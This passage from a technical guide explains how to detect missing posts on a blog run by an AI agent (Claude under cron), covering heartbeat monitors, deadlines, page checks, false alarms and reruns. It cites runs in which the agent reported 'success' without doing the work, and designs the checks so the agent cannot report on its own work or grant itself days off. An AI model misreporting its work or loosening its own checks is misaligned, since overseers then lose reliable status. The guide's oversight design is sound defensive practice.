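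## How operators detect a missing post

Few readers write to the owner about a post that never appeared, though they may write about one they dislike. The owner of the agent-run blog that fell silent for nine days was lucky that somebody asked. To find out sooner, an owner needs an alarm, but the most common kind can't detect a run that never started.

### Why an error alert isn't enough

A program has to be running to send an error alert, such as the line that the example wrapper prints for cron to mail. If the server is off, or somebody has deleted the job from cron's list, the program doesn't run and no alert goes out, so the owner's inbox looks the same as it does after a successful run.

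Cron doesn't detect missing posts. Davidovič explains that it makes no attempt to track the jobs it launches. Anacron, a related program, records when each job last launched and starts any missed daily jobs once the machine is back on. That would get a post out late, but it wouldn't alert the owner, and anacron does nothing while the machine is off.

A heartbeat monitor is a separate service that raises an alarm when an expected signal doesn't arrive by a deadline. The job sends the signal, usually called a ping, by requesting a private web address. Healthchecks is an open-source heartbeat monitor that its makers offer as a service at Healthchecks.io and that some universities and other organizations run themselves. The manual for WegC Healthchecks, a copy at the University of Graz, describes the technique as a dead man's switch and lists four failures it can detect: the machine is down,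 cron isn't running, the job ended with an error, or the job is taking abnormally long. The owner doesn't have to predict which failure will happen, because in each case the ping doesn't arrive on time.

The monitor should run on another company's equipment. Otherwise the power cut that stops the post could stop the alarm too.

### What each signal proves

A ping proves only what the test before it checked. The owner could base that test on any of six signals, listed here from weakest to strongest.

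| Signal | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler's last-run time | At best, that the scheduler reached the job's slot | Every fault in the run itself |
| Exit code 0 | The program ended normally | A refused upload, or work the agent never did |
| The agent's report | The model judged the task complete | Any mistake the model didn't notice |
| A complete file | The whole post is on the server's disk | A failed push |
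| The reply from the publishing API or git server | The receiver took the post | A post held as a draft, a failed rebuild, an old page in a cache |
| The public page | A stranger can read the post | False or unsuitable content, or a second copy elsewhere |

A task's last-run time can be wrong even about when the run started. AgentKit Works' tasks, for example, recorded the time they were due instead of the time they ran. The status a scheduler gives a run isn't much more reliable. The history of a cloud task records only how each session ended, and even that can change. According to Anthropic, a successful run's status becomes "Cancelled" if the owner archives its session, which can make it look as if the run failed.

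Marcus tested the exit code by making `claude -p` fail in two ways, twice each. In two runs, Claude had no permission to use its tools. In the other two, its data source kept returning an error. Claude's replies stated that it hadn't done the work, but all four runs returned exit code 0 and the result "success". Checking the `permission_denials` field would have caught the two runs without tool permission. Marcus concludes that only an external check could have caught the other two.

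The same thing had happened in Marcus's real work in August. A program that passed jobs to `claude -p` got exit code 0 and a normal charge, but no git commits. Marcus now counts any run without a commit as a failure. A check also needs current evidence. Another of his scheduled jobs reported a project's progress as 1/12 every day when it was already 2/12, because the job was reading a git branch that was three days old.

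Fetching the public page is a form of black-box monitoring, which Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines as testing a system's visible behaviour as a user would see it. Google counts a status code of 200 with the wrong content as an error, and says that only an end-to-end test can detect it. An ordinary uptime monitor, which requests the front page every few minutes, wouldn't catch a missing post, because the page still loads with yesterday's article on it.

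The owner can't tell from the public page why a post is missing, so the log should still include the other five signals. When the alarm goes off, the owner can go through them in order and find the last stage that worked.

### Checking the page before sending the ping

The standard recipe in the WegC manual adds the ping to the job's line in cron's list:

`8 6 * * * /home/me/backup.sh && curl ...`

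With `&&`, `curl` sends the ping only if the script returns exit code 0. The example wrapper also returns 0 when it finds a draft waiting for approval or pushes a post that the site then fails to display. With the standard recipe, both would count as a published post.

The wrapper should therefore send the ping itself, after looking at the page. This pseudocode adds that step.

```text
In step 4, after refreshing the repository:
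    if state/no-post.txt has a line for today:
        send the success ping
        finish 0 "no post planned"
    if today's post is already in git:
        confirm

In step 7, after the push:
    confirm

confirm:
    repeat for up to 15 minutes:
        fetch the post's public address, without logging in
        if  the status code is 200
        and the page shows today's date
        and its identifier is "daily-" plus today's date
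        and the article has at least 400 words
        and it ends with the same sentence as the file in git:
            send the success ping
            finish 0 "live"
        wait 30 seconds
    finish 77 "pushed, but the page is missing or wrong"
```

The original wrapper stopped once it found today's post in git. If the 05:00 run had pushed the post but the site had failed to rebuild, the 05:30 run would have reported "already published" without checking the site. The wrapper must now check the page as well.

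Each condition covers a different fault. Fetching the page without a login rules out a draft that only the owner can see. The date rules out an old article at the new address. The identifier, which the site's template can print in a hidden part of the page, distinguishes the scheduled post from anything else the owner published that day. Checking the length and the last sentence catches text lost during publication, as may have happened to the entries that broke off in Unmanned Ops's feed. These two checks would miss a post that the model stopped writing early, because the file and the page would match, so the wrapper still needs its rule against unfinished endings before the push.

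A script that checks for a missing post should request the ordinary address that readers use, without a cache-busting parameter, which might fetch a fresh copy while readers still get an old one. A test that the front page links to the new post is useful for the same reason.

The check can also fail because the server has lost its own connection, so a failed check doesn't always mean the blog has a problem. Marcus recommends copying a team that records three results: normal, faulty, and "the checker itself broke". The script should send no ping in either of the last two cases, but logging a different message for each helps the owner look for the fault in the right place.

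Anthropic's standard cloud environment blocks most addresses, so a ping from a job there would probably fail and set off a false alarm even though the post was live. The owner could permit the monitor's address and tell Claude to send the ping, but then the agent would be reporting on its own work. Healthchecks.io's *Simple and Effective Cron Job Monitoring* suggests a better general pattern, in which a small script tests a condition at regular intervals and pings only if it holds. The `confirm` step could run this way on any other machine, every 15 minutes from six o'clock.

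### Setting the deadline

An alarm at 06:00 would go off on every slightly slow morning. A better deadline leaves time for one last attempt, so the owner adds a line to cron's list that starts the wrapper again at 06:00. If the post is already live, this run just confirms it. If both earlier attempts failed, it has until 08:00:

06:00 + 45 minutes for a late start + 60 for the run + 15 for the page to appear = 08:00

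The late start leaves time for an earlier attempt to finish. The original wrapper exits immediately if another run holds the lock, so the owner should change `flock -n 9` to `flock -w 2700 9`, which waits up to 45 minutes. On a hosted scheduler, the same allowance covers some delays in starting the job. In GitHub's May 2025 incident, the average delay was 44 minutes, so many of the affected runs would have started too late.

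The wrapper's own time limits add up to about 30 minutes, so 60 minutes is generous. Hyperping, another monitoring service, suggests the same proportion in its manual, with a ten-minute allowance for a script that takes five. The last 15 minutes match the time `confirm` waits for the page.

According to UGA PD Healthchecks, a copy of the monitoring software at the University of Georgia, a check with a cron schedule becomes "late" at the scheduled time and "down" after a further period called the grace time. The owner should schedule the check for 05:00, when the first attempt starts, with a grace time of three hours, so that the alarm goes off at 08:00 if no ping has arrived. A schedule of 06:00 with a two-hour grace time would also put the alarm at 08:00, but a ping sent before 06:00 wouldn't count. If the post went live at 05:20 and the server then lost power before the 06:00 run could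 send another ping, the owner would get a missing-post alarm even though the post was online.

The monitor also has to use the server's time zone. Inet Healthchecks' *Configuring Checks* notes that cron normally follows the machine's local time, and the monitor has a field for the time zone. The WegC manual says a mismatch is the likely cause if pings always arrive an hour early or late.

Anyone who knows the ping address can send a false success, so it shouldn't be in a public repository or in the settings that the wrapper loads for the agent. Pasting it into a chat can also send one, because some chat programs fetch every link to show a preview. Inet Healthchecks can ignore these fetches by accepting only POST requests, but the wrapper's `curl` command must then use POST too.

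### Deadlines that count from the last success

Some monitors measure the time since the last success instead of checking at a fixed hour. GitLab, for example, has its jobs send a timestamp when they succeed, and sets a maximum age for it. Robust Perception's *idempotent cron jobs are operable cron jobs* recommends an alarm after 26 hours for a daily job, which allows one day plus two hours for the run. That works for a blog, but the deadline depends on when the last post went live. If Monday's post went live at 07:50, the alarm for a missing Tuesday post would come at 09:50.

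Prometheus' *Alerting*, part of the manual for a widely used monitoring program, recommends waiting long enough for two full runs. Its example is a job that runs every four hours, takes one hour, and gets a limit of ten hours:

2 × (4 + 1) = 10 hours

For a daily job that takes an hour, the same calculation gives an alarm threshold of 2 × (24 + 1) = 50 hours. One missing post would never set off the alarm, because the next day's post would reset the clock. Prometheus advises scheduling the job more often if a single failed run is unacceptable. The three attempts each morning do that, and the 08:00 deadline applies to the morning as a whole rather than to each attempt.

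### Declaring a day without a post

If the owner doesn't want a post on 25 December, the missing ping would cause a false alarm. To prevent this, Healthchecks lets the owner pause the check, and by default the next ping starts it again. But if the job fails on 26 December, no ping arrives and the check stays paused, so the blog could go weeks without a post or an alarm.

A dated line in the repository is safer because it expires by itself. The pseudocode looks for it in `state/no-post.txt`:

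`2026-12-25 Christmas`

On that date the wrapper sends the ping without starting Claude, so the ping means "today went as planned" rather than "today's post is live". To distinguish the two cases, the wrapper can also send what CFA Institute's *Pinging API* calls a "log" signal, which records a message without reporting success or failure.

In the example, the agent can't give itself a day off by adding a date to the list of days off. The wrapper resets the folder to the server's copy right before it reads that list, and later it commits only the post and the topic list, so the next reset would remove any date the agent added.

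Some blogs should skip a day when there is nothing to write about. Ordinary code should make that decision rather than the agent, for instance by counting the notes added since yesterday, because an agent that couldn't open the notes might conclude that there were none. The owner should limit how many days in a row the blog can skip. Four days without notes may mean a holiday, or that the notes have stopped reaching the server.

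### What a late discovery costs

For a fault that persists until somebody repairs it, the loss is simple to calculate:

missing posts = number of faults × days each one lasts

Suppose a daily blog has six such faults a year. If the owner discovers each one after nine days and repairs it at once, the blog loses 6 × 9 = 54 posts. If an alarm goes off at 08:00 on the first morning of each fault, the blog loses at most six posts, and possibly none, because the owner can still publish that day's post late.

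| How the owner finds out | Days lost per fault | Posts lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks after nine days | 9 | 54 |
| The owner looks at the blog once a week | 4 on average | 24 |
| An alarm 50 hours after the last success | 2 | 12 |
| An alarm at 08:00 the same morning | At most 1 | At most 6 |

The figure of six faults is invented, but the ratio between the rows doesn't depend on it. Even a weekly reminder to look at the blog would save more than half of the 54 posts, and it costs nothing to set up.

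The alarm shortens only the time it takes to discover a failure. With three-day repairs, the blog would still lose up to 18 posts a year even if the owner learned of each failure immediately. But in Wu's system, finding a failure usually took far longer than repairing it, which is a good reason to start with the alarm.

An alert at 08:00 does little for faults that clear on their own, such as those that cause the scattered missing posts in the six-stage model. By then it is too late to post on time, so a retry helps more than an alert.

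### False alarms and unread alerts

False alarms make real ones easier to ignore. Suppose the alarm catches all six faults in a year but also goes off wrongly once a fortnight. Fewer than one in five of the year's 32 alarms would be real. Google reports that the team behind its Bigtable database system got so many alerts that engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the problems that affected users. The team turned off its email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target to work on the causes.

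A single lost ping can cause a false alarm, so the WegC recipe sets `curl` to retry up to five times after a temporary error. It also sets `curl` to give up after ten seconds so that the monitoring step doesn't hang the job it monitors.

Reporting failures too early has the same effect. According to UGA PD Healthchecks' *Signaling failures*, a job can add `/fail` or its exit code to the ping address to alert the owner to a problem without waiting for the deadline. But if the 05:00 attempt did this, the owner might get up to deal with a fault that the 05:30 attempt was about to clear. Only the last attempt should send a failure signal, though earlier ones can send log signals.

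Robust Perception suggests setting the alarm for working hours, reasoning that a person who gets the message at 10 a.m. is more likely to act properly than one who gets it at 7. An alarm at 08:00 UTC reaches an owner in New York at 3 or 4 a.m., depending on the season. That owner could extend the grace time to seven hours, which moves the alarm to noon UTC. When the agent fails to post, the owner would publish later in the day but could still meet the right date.

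An accurate alarm is also useless if nobody sees it. Marcus's log recorded a failure every morning for three weeks, and nobody opened it. Mail from cron is only a little better. The WegC manual notes that a job that prints anything sends a message every day, so the owner may overlook an error among the routine messages.

Some pipelines send the owner a link whenever a post goes live, as Cwynar's does on WhatsApp. The link makes the post easy to read, but when a post is missing, the owner has to notice that no link came.

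Healthchecks sends an alert when a check changes to "down" and, by default, doesn't repeat it during the outage. Because that one message could go to a spam folder, the manual recommends several channels, such as email and a phone notification. Owners can also turn on an email reminder that repeats every hour or every day until the job recovers, and a daily reminder is enough for a daily blog.

### Automatic reruns

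Robust Perception argues that a single failed run should never require someone to intervene, and recommends scheduling a job at least twice as often as necessary so that the next run can fix the failure. This works only if a rerun can't publish the same post twice. The dated filename and the check of the server's copy prevent such duplicates.

With three attempts, chance failures should almost never reach the owner. If each attempt failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail on one day in 1,000:

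0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is about once in three years. So when the 08:00 alarm does go off, the cause is probably something a retry wouldn't fix, such as an expired key.

Restarting can make things worse. Google describes engineers who kill a stuck data job and restart it, which throws away all the finished work if the job hasn't saved any. The version of the wrapper that saves the research, draft and edit separately avoids this loss.

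A retry from a different machine is more likely to succeed. Healthchecks can send its alarm as a webhook, a request to another program's web address, and Anthropic's cloud tasks can start when such a request arrives with the right token. If the server had died overnight, the monitor could start a cloud task at 08:00 to write the day's post. The task would need the repository's instructions and permission to push to main, and it would run without the wrapper's checks. If the server came back while the task was running and also tried to publish, git would reject the second push because the first would have changed main.

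Anthropic passes any text in the request to Claude as untrusted data, so the instructions have to be in the task's saved prompt. The owner should still get the alarm, because otherwise the cloud task might publish every post for a month while the server stayed broken.

### Who watches the monitor

A heartbeat monitor can also fail. Its owner may let the account lapse, change phone numbers, or leave a check paused. In Wu's system, the job meant to detect stopped jobs was down for a week.

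The Prometheus documentation recommends testing the whole route from the first signal to the final email, instead of putting a separate alert on each part. It also suggests running a second monitor outside the first system. For a blog, the wrapper could ping two services run by different companies, which takes one more line of code. A missing post would then go unnoticed only if both services failed or both sent their alerts to the same address and it no longer worked.

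Nobody can extend this chain forever, so at some point a person has to test the alarm. Google's *Monitoring* warns that an alert may not fire for months or years after somebody sets it up. It divides testing into three parts:

- whether the measured value changes when it should;
- whether that change triggers the alert;
- whether the alert reaches the right place.

On the blog, these correspond to a missing ping, a "down" status at the monitor, and a message on the owner's phone.

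### Testing the alarm

The tests below need the separate account and test repository used earlier with the fake `claude`, plus a separate check at the monitor. If that check has a grace time of a few minutes, the operator doesn't have to wait until 08:00.

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The run never starts | Put `#` before the job's lines in cron's list | No new log, no ping, then the alarm |
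| The prompt is empty | Commit an empty `prompts/daily.md` and push it to the test server | The wrapper stops before starting Claude, then the alarm |
| The push fails | Run `git remote set-url --push origin /nowhere` | `exit=74 post written but not pushed`, then the alarm |

Disabling the schedule is the most important test, because an error alert in the wrapper can't fire if the wrapper never runs. If no alert reaches the owner's phone, the owner should check whether the alarm needs a message from the job to go off.

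If the owner empties the prompt file only in the job's folder, step 4 restores it from the server and the run publishes normally. No alarm goes off, which looks like a fault in the alarm even though nothing failed. If the owner pushes the empty file and the wrapper doesn't check for this, Claude may write a complete article about anything. That article would pass every test of the page and the wrapper would send the ping, so the missing alarm would show a real gap in detection.

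Blocking the push tests whether the wrapper sends a ping whenever the agent finishes, even if the push fails. The command changes only the push address, so the wrapper can still fetch the latest version and reach step 7. Afterwards, the owner should restore the old address and confirm that the next ping returns the check to "up".

None of these tests sends the owner an alert through the real blog's check. A request to that check's address with `/fail` at the end tests the alert channels in a minute, but it doesn't test the deadline. For a full test, the owner can let the post go out as usual and stop the wrapper from sending its ping that morning. The alarm should arrive at 08:00 even though the post was published.

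Operators can reasonably test a missing-post alarm once a quarter. The alarm may not fire for a year because the blog is working well, so a regular test is a better guide to whether it still works than how recently it fired. For the same reason, Google's suggestion that alerts unused for more than a quarter are candidates for removal fits this alarm poorly.

### What a person still has to read

The checks can confirm that a page has the right date, identifier, length and last sentence, but not that its content is true or fair. A model could read each post before the ping, though the judge models that Advani and Rahman tested were too unreliable to replace a person.

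Some faults are visible only to someone who has read the earlier posts or knows the work behind them. These include a subject that returns every few days under a new title, a figure that never changes, and articles that contain a little less each month. Anyone who knew Marcus's project could have seen that 1/12 was out of date, but the report was complete, on time and in the correct format.

Wu's habit of reading for half an hour each week suits these faults best, and that is about enough time for seven posts of 500 to 800 words. The owner should read them on the public site, where a missing picture or broken code block is visible, and compare a few claims with the original notes. Posts that could hurt somebody still need approval before publication, because a weekly reading comes too late for them.
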